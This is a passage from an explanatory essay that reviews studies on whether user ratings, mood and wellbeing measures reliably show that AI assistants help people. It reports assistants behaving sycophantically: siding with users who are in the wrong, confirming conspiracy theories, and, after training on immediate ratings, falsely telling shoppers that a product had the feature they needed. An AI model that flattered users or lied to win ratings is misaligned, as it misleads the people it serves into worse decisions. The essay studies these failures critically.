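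Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they were that their conversations were over. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. After the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were also almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

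A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation with a chatbot and answered questions about a month later. The chatbot's warmth made no clear difference to their interest in AI companionship, which suggests that repeated use produced the effect.

People's relationships with the chatbot did not seem to be growing deeper, as friendships often do when they become less exciting. Their sense that the chatbot understood them and that they were connected to it declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Missing a chatbot need not be a bad sign by itself, because people miss their friends too.

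Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. If liking and wanting each went up or down at random, a quarter of people would show this pattern, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When warm conversations about personal matters were compared with cold ones about policy, there was one extra person for every 11.

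The evidence for wanting has two other weaknesses. The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so they couldn't see who would have come back unprompted. At the end, they offered people the chance to say goodbye, which took extra time, and 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But some people say goodbye to be polite, and people who had talked to warm versions of the chatbot were not reliably more likely to do it than people who had talked to cold ones.

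The other weakness is that steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one, both slightly outside the range used in the trial. People may have enjoyed the warmer model at first partly because it agreed with them.

The caterer who keeps returning to the comforting assistant in the evenings, while wishing she didn't, wants the conversations without endorsing that want. If the developer trained on retention, her return visits would count in the assistant's favour. Asking her whether she still enjoys the conversations would give a better signal, but it wouldn't show whether they do her any good.

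### Mood at the end, and wellbeing weeks later

People in Kirk and colleagues' trial who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after each conversation. The relationship-seeking versions left them feeling 2.5 points better than the relationship-avoiding ones, though this benefit shrank over the month. All participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

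| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 points |
| Interest in future AI companionship | +5.8 points |
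| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

The confidence interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely. But this result compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it provides little evidence about whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. The closest evidence on that comes from the group who had only one conversation. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had one such conversation, while people who discussed policy for a month did slightly better than those who discussed it once. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, so other differences between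 the groups could explain these results.

A mood reading can also penalize a conversation that does no lasting harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or a relationship, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Participants answered questions about mood and wellbeing before the conversation and straight after it, and about 95% returned to answer them again two to three weeks later.

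Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. A developer who trained an assistant on users' mood at the end of a conversation would have taught it to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies, with no lasting benefit to them.

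At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. Yet the people who had discussed personal problems ended up no better off than the hobby group. Depression or anxiety had become noticeably worse for roughly 6–8% of people in every group.

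This is good evidence that a single conversation did not produce a large, quick gain in wellbeing, but weaker evidence that the advice was useless. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped a little or not at all. The questionnaires measured how people felt, not whether they had slept better, found a job or made up with a sister. Two or three weeks is also a short time for career advice to show benefits. In Levitt's coin-toss study, the benefit of making a change took longer than two months to appear.

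At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. The hobby group showed the same one-point difference, and wellbeing improved at least as much among those in it who followed the advice, so these comparisons don't show that the advice itself worked. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to report that things are going well. A developer who surveyed only the users who took the assistant's advice would therefore get favorable results for almost any assistant.

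*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, is a small study that compares preference and wellbeing directly. It reanalyses 36,027 messages between 52 people and Replika, an AI companion app, from an earlier 21-day trial. How much people liked the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. Liking was associated with signs such as emotional distress, negative self-talk and talking about the chatbot as someone close. Loneliness and declines in self-esteem and social health were associated with a largely different set of signs.

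With 52 people, this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about four times in ten. The thesis also sorts messages using 44 codes, enough that a couple of associations with any given outcome would probably arise by chance unless the analysis corrected for this. The finding is consistent with the larger trials but would not be persuasive alone.

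### Being told you are right

The pleasant conversations in the studies so far did little to help or harm people. Flattering advice is more clearly harmful. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 widely used models side with the user. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only those where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

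They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation about a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not.

On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model in the live conversations rated themselves about a point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's judgements were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised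 or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

Being less willing to apologise is not always against a person's interests. If the caterer's business partner had been bullying her, an assistant that told her to stand firm could have helped her. This objection is weak for the imagined disputes, where most outsiders agreed that the person was in the wrong, but stronger for the live conversations, where nobody had heard the other side.

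Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or a critical model, so both groups should have contained similar mixes of people who were right and people who were wrong. The models still led the groups to different conclusions, and people preferred the model that took their side. Because the study had no neutral version, we can't tell how much the sycophantic model inflated people's confidence and how much the critical one deflated it. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

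One of the experiments also suggests that giving a reply a low rating does little to protect people from its influence. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. People who thought the reply came from an AI rated it lower in quality and trusted it less, but the sycophantic replies changed their judgements just as much.

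The word "dependence" in the study's title somewhat overstates the evidence, because people said they would return but the researchers did not observe whether they did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term evidence. It reports five studies with 3,075 people in total, one of which lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the US census. By the end of the three weeks, people using a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions.

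When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between styles of reply, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, though they did not think its advice was better. This finding is useful to developers because it shows that users can distinguish feeling understood from getting better advice when asked, a distinction that a single preference vote would not show.

Kirk and colleagues found no harm to social health from a warm chatbot over four weeks, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the result above. Warmth differs from agreement, even though steering raised both. Kirk and colleagues also asked about loneliness and the size of people's social networks, where changes may take longer to appear. Network size also wouldn't show whether people found their friends a little more tiresome to talk to.

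### Thumbs-up in ordinary use

Experiments can show what flattery does, but not how often it happens or how people rate it when nobody is paying them. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence on both by analysing conversations with Claude. They used language models to look for risks to users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. In the most serious cases, the assistant agreed that a user was under surveillance, declared someone's partner a narcissist, or wrote all of a user's messages to a love interest and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

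Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

The ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern was similar across topics. Users therefore didn't find these conversations unpleasant or suspicious enough to mark them down.

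The risk of harm doesn't establish that harm occurred, though, and the high ratings have a fairly innocent explanation. In nearly all of the conversations where the assistant passed moral judgement, the user had asked it to. People tend to be pleased when they ask for a verdict or a finished message and get one, just as they are with a recipe. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some may also want to defer to someone else. We can't learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings how the same people would have rated a reply that helped them reach their own verdict.

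The low ratings from users who had acted against their own values are only limited evidence that ratings register harm once it becomes visible. Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret in the conversation, such as a user complaining that a message the assistant wrote "wasn't me". Someone who comes back to complain is likely to give a low rating. But if the caterer sends a resignation letter that the assistant drafted, regrets it a month later and never reopens the conversation, her original thumbs-up remains unchanged.

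People who act on a false belief don't necessarily discover that it is false. Sharma and colleagues found users who had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed, and most of these users still believed the theories.

Claude's preference model did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues compared it with an artificial scorer that always picked a reply without this problem when one was available. The 32 replies to a prompt often included one, but the preference model sometimes picked a disempowering reply instead. The size of the gap between the two scorers is uncertain because the grader was noisy. For example, it sometimes graded the same advice more favorably because the assistant had added a phrase like "but you know best".

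### Ratings that follow real help

The same studies also contain evidence in favour of ratings. In two comparisons from Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of helpfulness agreed with the health scores, while early ratings of liking did not. People found the warm chatbots more likeable and engaging but no more helpful, and the warm chatbots did not improve their health. People who discussed personal matters liked the chatbot more at first than people who discussed policy, but over the month they rated it about 4 points less helpful, and they finished with slightly worse emotional health.

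This pattern appears in only two comparisons, and the second may be a coincidence. People learn new facts from a debate about housing policy, so they may call it helpful for reasons unrelated to their emotional health. Still, the pattern is encouraging because developers can easily ask users whether a reply was helpful as well as whether they liked it.

Luettgau and colleagues' results also support delayed ratings more than they first appear to. The ratings were misleading when they were used to compare people who followed the advice with people who didn't, since those people differed in other ways. But when the researchers compared randomly assigned groups, the ratings agreed with the wellbeing scores. Advice about personal problems did no better than conversations about hobbies on either measure. In half of the personal conversations, the chatbot had access to the person's questionnaire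 answers and other details. People who followed this tailored advice rated it slightly more helpful than people who followed untailored advice did, and the tailored group's wellbeing was slightly higher at the follow-up. The tailored advice still did no better than talking about hobbies, but a developer who used the delayed ratings to choose between tailored and untailored advice would have chosen the better one.

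People who said straight after the conversation that they planned to follow the advice were more likely to have done so weeks later. Their immediate ratings of the advice's value and safety did not clearly improve the prediction beyond this stated intention, perhaps because people had already considered both when forming it. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more, so following advice does not by itself show that the advice was good.

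Warmth does not always come at the expense of substance. *When AI Gives Advice*, a 2025 paper, describes two studies in which 210 experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies to the same questions on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from the same source again. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts were not seeking advice for themselves, and nobody checked what happened to people who took the advice, so the studies are better evidence that the replies were good than that users' ratings of them are reliable.

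Negative feedback is probably more trustworthy than praise. A user who writes that the code crashes, or that her contract says sixty days, has usually noticed a real problem. In the experiments with inserted errors, such complaints helped models fix mistakes. Silence and praise are harder to interpret because they can mean either that the reply was right or that the user missed an error.

### Which tasks the signals suit

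Anderson and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences works well when the person can judge success immediately, such as when an assistant follows instructions, explains something clearly or produces working code. The evidence above broadly supports this, but users can judge some of these examples better than others. A user who asks for a table in alphabetical order can see at a glance whether she got one. She can run a script and see whether it works today, but not whether it will corrupt her records at the end of the month. If she asks for an explanation, she may find it clear without realizing that it is false.

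| Task | What the user can judge at the end | What a high rating leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatting a table or shortening a letter | Whether the result is what she asked for | Very little |
| Fixing a script | Whether it runs on the cases she tries | Faults that appear later |
| Explaining a subject | Whether she followed the explanation | Whether it is true, and whether she could now manage alone |
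| Light conversation or a game | Whether she enjoyed it | What she would have done with the time, if it becomes a habit |
| A quarrel with a friend | Whether she felt understood | Whether she was in the wrong |
| Leaving a job | Whether the reply was kind, clear and relevant | How either choice would turn out |

Immediate ratings are good enough to train on for tasks in the first row, and for those in the second if the developer also tests the code. For explanations, someone who knows the subject also needs to check accuracy. For tasks in the last two rows, a user can usefully report that the assistant misread her question or lectured her, but a high score is poor evidence that it served her well. In quarrels, the studies of sycophancy suggest that a high score can be a sign that the assistant served her badly.

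Momentary feelings are a suitable measure for fewer tasks, such as a joke, a game or half an hour's company, where enjoyment is most of what people want. Even there, they suit a single conversation better than a month of them. Evidence that people grew sadder about losing a chatbot while finding it less engaging suggests this. Momentary feelings are a bad measure of any conversation about a problem, because people may feel worse after discussing a problem than after discussing their hobbies, and the difference can disappear within three weeks.

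Many conversations combine several of these tasks. The caterer's question about leaving her job included one about when her clients pay, which she could have settled by calling two of them that afternoon. A rating she gave after those calls would be good evidence about the frank assistant's warning, but still poor evidence about whether she should resign.

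## Asking later, when the consequences are known

If the caterer rates the frank assistant after phoning her clients, her rating depends on something she knows, whereas a rating at the end of the chat depends partly on what she hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting months for the consequences of every reply would make training too slow, so a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees this outcome before giving a rating.

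### How an immediate rating rewards false hope

Liang and colleagues assume that advice pays off after the conversation, when the user acts on it. They define her utility as the sum of the rewards she receives while acting, with distant rewards counting for less. When the conversation ends she has received none of them, so her rating can reflect only a prediction. They distinguish two predictions:

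- *Foresight value* is the utility she expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends.
- *Hindsight value* is the utility that a separate model of the world expects, given what she goes on to do.

An assistant can raise a user's foresight value by giving her better advice or by making her more optimistic. Suppose a user is deciding whether to resign from her job and start a catering business. The business is worth +1 to her if clients pay promptly and −1 if they pay late, while staying in her job is worth 0. The true chance of prompt payment is 30%, but an encouraging assistant convinces her that it is 90%. Her foresight value for resigning is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she rates the conversation highly. The hindsight value, calculated by a world model that uses the true chance, is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

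If training rewards foresight value, every ten percentage points of extra confidence add 0.2 to the reward. If it rewards hindsight value, her confidence affects the reward only by changing what she does, and talking her into resigning lowers the reward from 0 to −0.4.

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop, where a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see the shop's records, which cover eight features of each product but leave some unspecified. The customer has to ask about the features. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature she requires. If the product has the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any product that has it, divided by the price she paid.

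In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Television A costs $1,807 and Television B costs $1,475, and both can play them. Television C costs $953, but the records don't specify whether it can.

| What she buys | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A | 1,475 / 1,807 = 0.82 |
| B | 1,475 / 1,475 = 1 |
| C, if it turns out not to play 3D films | −1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that all three could play 3D films, and she chose C. As far as she knew, C met her needs and cost $522 less than B. A chatbot trained with hindsight told her that C's records didn't mention 3D and recommended B. If she compared the two conversations right away, she would have good reason to prefer the one with the false claim. She would change her mind when she tried to watch a 3D film and found that C couldn't play it.

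### What training with hindsight achieved

The training used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instead of humans to play the customer, simulate the outcomes and choose the better of two conversations. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these choices for each kind of advice. In the main version of the method, which they call partial hindsight, the rater is given information about how the chosen product turned out but not about whether another would have been better.

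The results below are for a small Llama 2 model trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1 after rescaling.

| What the rater saw | Average satisfaction | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| An outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| An outcome simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

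With immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Their average utility was −0.71, which means at least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Liang and colleagues found the same conflict between satisfaction and utility when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

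Training in the shop also had modest effects on other tasks. A Llama 3 model's average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each. Each participant received a shopping task with a required feature, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and returns were used to measure regret.

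| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two immediate ratings could easily be due to chance, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. A few minutes later, the same people rated the chatbots a full point apart. This is strong evidence that when a question is asked can matter more than who answers it.

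The study is weaker evidence about advice on careers or relationships. The participants spent none of their own money, the researchers chose the requirement for them, and whether a television plays 3D films has a clear yes-or-no answer. The participants also learned the outcome immediately, so they had no time to get used to it or to forget what the chatbot had told them.

Liang and colleagues also compared the simulated rater with people in ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 participants. It chose the same conversation as the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish much, since a rater that agreed with the majority three times in four would match all ten about 6% of the time. Predicting which shop a customer will prefer is also much easier than predicting what a widower will be glad to have talked about.

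### Keeping the conversation away from the simulator

The method depends on keeping the assistant's claims out of the simulated outcome. If the simulator's prompt includes the assistant's false claim that television C plays 3D films, the simulator may describe a family happily watching one, and training will reward the lie. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt and using the facts about the products and what the customer did instead.

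They argue that this independence matters more than accuracy. A simulator may be wrong about the world, but the assistant gains nothing from misleading statements if they can't change the simulator's beliefs. The small model's results support this, since it simulated outcomes less accurately but still produced an assistant with positive utility.

But the assistant can still influence what the user does, and the simulator may overrate some choices. Suppose the simulator puts the chance of prompt payment at 60% when it is really 30%. Resigning would then score 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, so training would reward any reply that got the caterer to resign, whether honest or not. This problem hardly arises in the shop, where the simulator can look up the answer in a table, but for a career decision it would have to forecast well. The rater also still reads the conversation, so a charming reply can earn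 a better rating than its outcome justifies.

Partial hindsight also doesn't show users the better options they missed. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A has them and costs $950, and dishwasher B has them and costs $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only A had them, so she bought it. The racks worked as promised and she had no reason to complain, but she had paid $180 more than necessary. Her utility was 770/950, or 0.81. The overdraft that neither assistant mentioned to the caterer is a similar omission. A rater who could see every product's full details would notice that B also had adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues tested a version with such a rater, but outside a simulation nobody has a complete list of the options.

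The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows, at a rate that depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted. If each month counts 90% as much as the month before, the first three months carry 27% of the total weight, the first year 72% and the first two years 92%. A three-month simulation of the caterer's new business would therefore leave out most of what mattered to her.

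### What waiting doesn't fix

A developer could avoid the simulator's mistakes by waiting for real outcomes, but outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose careful advice works out for 70% of the people who take it and careless advice for 60%. If we pair one person from each group at random, only the careful advice works out in 28% of pairs, and only the careless advice in 18%. So when the two results differ, the careless advice looks better 39% of the time. Over thousands of pairs, the careful advice will look better overall, as long as people's luck is independent.

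Luck that affects everyone at once doesn't average out. If a recession begins in the spring, most people who opened a business over the winter will regret the advice that encouraged them, and training on their ratings will make the assistant discourage new businesses. Simulation is better here because a developer can simulate the same decision in a hundred different years and average the results.

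People also get used to things. After a year of running her business, the caterer may no longer think about the sleepless nights, or she may take for granted the freedom that delighted her in the first month. If she says she is content, it may be because she has lowered her expectations, as people who adapt to hardship can do. Asking her after one month, six months and a year would show how her answers changed, but it wouldn't settle which answer to train on.

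By then the caterer also has a decision to defend. One remedy is to show the conversation and its outcome to a stranger, who has no choice to justify. But the stranger may misjudge what the caterer cares about, and might see only a failed business even if the caterer considers the year she ran it the best of her life.

Hindsight corrects false beliefs about consequences, but not changes in what someone wants. Liang and colleagues treat the user's preferences as fixed, and in their shop example the required feature never changes. Suppose a chatbot persuades the customer that 3D films are a gimmick. She buys television C, finds that it can't play them and is delighted to have saved $522. Her utility is −1 by her original requirement and 1 by her new one. She would be equally satisfied with the television whether the chatbot had given her sensible advice or worn her down.

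Finally, many people won't answer. If 30% of users reply to a follow-up and 70% of those who reply are satisfied, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere between 21% and 91%. If 95% reply, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, the range is only 66.5% to 71.5%. But those participants had signed up for a study, and an ordinary user who gets a survey three weeks after a chat has little reason to open it.

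### Signals that arrive sooner

For personal advice, a developer can neither look up the outcome nor easily wait for it. Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals for such conversations, which require very different amounts of resources. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true. Repeated for weeks, it can delay the user in looking honestly at the situation, but ratings of individual replies would never penalise that effect.

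The easiest option is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists have linked to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting her to consider the other person's point of view, or comforting her without endorsing her interpretation. A language model could do this as soon as the assistant writes the reply. Nobody yet knows how well such scores predict what happens to users, and Anderson and colleagues say that finding out will take work across several disciplines. The behaviours are also easy to imitate. An assistant rewarded for inviting another perspective may ask "How do you think he sees it?" in every reply, even to someone describing an assault.

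Developers can already change some behaviours of this kind. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data about personal guidance, and the model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The improvement extended to other subjects. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic also says that how to measure good guidance is still an open question.

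A more expensive option is a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out for the user. Each reply then earns the change in the prediction:

credit for a reply = prediction after the reply − prediction before it

Suppose the model first predicts that the caterer will rate the frank conversation 3 out of 5 when asked three months later. After the warning about late payments, it predicts 4, and she eventually gives 4.5. The warning gets a credit of +1, and the rest of the conversation gets +0.5. The same warning got −1.33 when the credit depended on her feelings at the time.

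Mistakes in the predictions do little harm if her real rating eventually arrives. If the model had wrongly lowered its prediction to 2 after the warning, the warning would have received a reward of −1 and the rest +2.5. The total would still be 1.5, her final rating minus the first prediction. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It gives a learner more frequent rewards without changing which behaviour is best overall. That guarantee disappears if the developer uses the last prediction in place of the real rating, because the model is then just another proxy.

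Such a model also has to be trained on many conversations with known outcomes. It may learn more about the users than about the replies, for example that people with savings tend to be happy with whatever they decide. And as Anderson and colleagues stress, developers still have to choose which outcome it should predict.

The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations by how they ended, preferring those that led to clarity or little regret over those that ended with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The developer then doesn't have to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome. But the caterer can live through the consequences of only one conversation, so the comparison is usually between different people with different savings, clients and luck. For a fair comparison, the developer has to assign people to assistants at random and then stay in touch with them.

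Critics object that this information is noisy, biased and private, and that collecting it could encourage surveillance. Anderson and colleagues largely accept these objections. They suggest asking only people who agree to be asked, collecting as little as possible, and using the answers to evaluate models before training on them. They also point out that engagement and retention already affect people's lives, and nobody checks how. Their proposal is reasonable, but asking only volunteers makes the problem of missing answers worse.

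### How much AI use changes wellbeing

Developers could measure users' general wellbeing to avoid arguing about which outcome matters in each conversation. But wellbeing barely responds even to large changes in how people use AI.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and that group also saw more people in person. The researchers detected no change in that group's emotional state or broader wellbeing.

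Because Zhao and colleagues assigned people at random, this is evidence that AI use itself makes people slightly lonelier. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.19. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers had also designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and estimates of effects smaller than a study was designed to detect are often too high. However, the difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again, at 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered.

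The probable explanation is that AI replaced some everyday contact with other people, which is a problem for every kind of rating. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. The assistant's recipes may all have deserved five stars, but if the harm is that someone didn't phone her mother, she won't notice it when she rates the recipe, even if the developer asks her a month later.

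Changing the assistant instead of removing it has even smaller effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the voices ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. People with personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own. Participants' initial loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77, so these effects are about 0.05 standard deviations or less.

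Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for how long people used the chatbot each day. But the experiment itself affected that time, since people talked to the voices for longer than they typed, and adjusting for it can create or hide differences between the groups. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the month of use was good for people overall.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, so long sessions may have caused these outcomes, but a bad month could equally have made someone lonely and given them more time to chat.

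Studies disagree about whether the amount of AI use is related to wellbeing. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. Faisal reports that active days, minutes and conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or people's sense of their own capability. People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all four, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge. Faisal also cites a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely than others to experience moderate depression.

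Anthropic did not assign anyone to use AI deliberately, and people who do so may be more deliberate about everything. Over the six months, participants' sense of capability fell by an average of 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Increased use of Claude didn't explain the fall. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which might make anyone feel less capable.

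凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, includes a more troubling detail. People who told interviewers that AI had weakened one of their skills did not rate their capability any lower. They could still get the work done as long as they had the AI. Ruth, who now asks an assistant what to write to her sister, might likewise report feeling capable. Those interviewees did score lower on relationships and self-knowledge, so a survey that covered only capability would have missed the difference.

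### How many people a comparison takes

Effects this small require very large trials. Suppose a developer randomly gives people one of two versions of an assistant and later compares their average wellbeing. If the true difference is d standard deviations, the standard formula for the number of people per version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

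| Difference in standard deviations | People per version | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 175 | The effect that Zhao and colleagues planned to detect |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | Their estimate for loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | The larger effects of voice in the OpenAI and MIT trial |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 | A fifth of the effect of giving up AI |

Successive versions of an assistant usually differ much less than having an assistant differs from having none, so a difference of 0.02 is a plausible guess for an ordinary update.

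A trial needs fewer people if the developer measures them before it as well as after. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, the number needed falls by 64%, from 1,570 to about 565 and from 39,000 to about 14,000. Zhao and colleagues surveyed people repeatedly, which is partly why their study of 625 people could detect an effect of 0.10.

Random error in the answers and dropout also increase the number of people needed. 凤凰网 puts the internal consistency of Anthropic's questionnaire at 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that its questions agreed perfectly. At 0.65, random error raises the number of people needed by about half. Only 28% of Anthropic's March participants answered again in September. At that rate, each version would need about 140,000 people enrolled to get 39,000 answers.

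A company with hundreds of millions of users could run this trial, but the result would be of very little use for training. If the two groups of 39,000 each receive 500 replies per person, the trial produces one number for 39 million replies. That number may show that one version is better for people, but it doesn't show which replies were good or bad, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of such labels.

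Asking about a particular decision is far more efficient than asking about life in general. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, 64% of buyers regretted their purchase with one chatbot and 23% with the other. A trial could detect a difference that large with about 20 buyers per version. Real decisions produce smaller and messier differences, but answers to a question like "Do you regret resigning?" are still likely to depend more on the assistant's advice than answers about life in general. Such a question can't detect effects unrelated to the decision, such as a user seeing less of her friends.

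General wellbeing is therefore better suited to auditing an assistant than to training it. Before releasing a major update, or once a year, a developer could compare versions in a large randomised trial and check whether people became lonelier or less capable. Only such a trial would reveal loneliness caused by using an assistant for practical tasks, because nothing in the conversations looks wrong.

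The same trials can test signals that are easier to collect. To learn whether inviting another perspective helps people, a developer can give half of the participants an assistant that does so more often and compare how the two groups are doing months later. For ratings, it can check whether the version that users call more helpful also leaves them with fewer regrets. Each trial provides only one check, so confidence builds slowly. With ten pairs of versions, a correlation of 0.6 between a signal and wellbeing would still be compatible with no relationship. The developer also has to repeat the check after starting to train on the signal, since training can break the correlation.

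## Who decides what counts as the user's good

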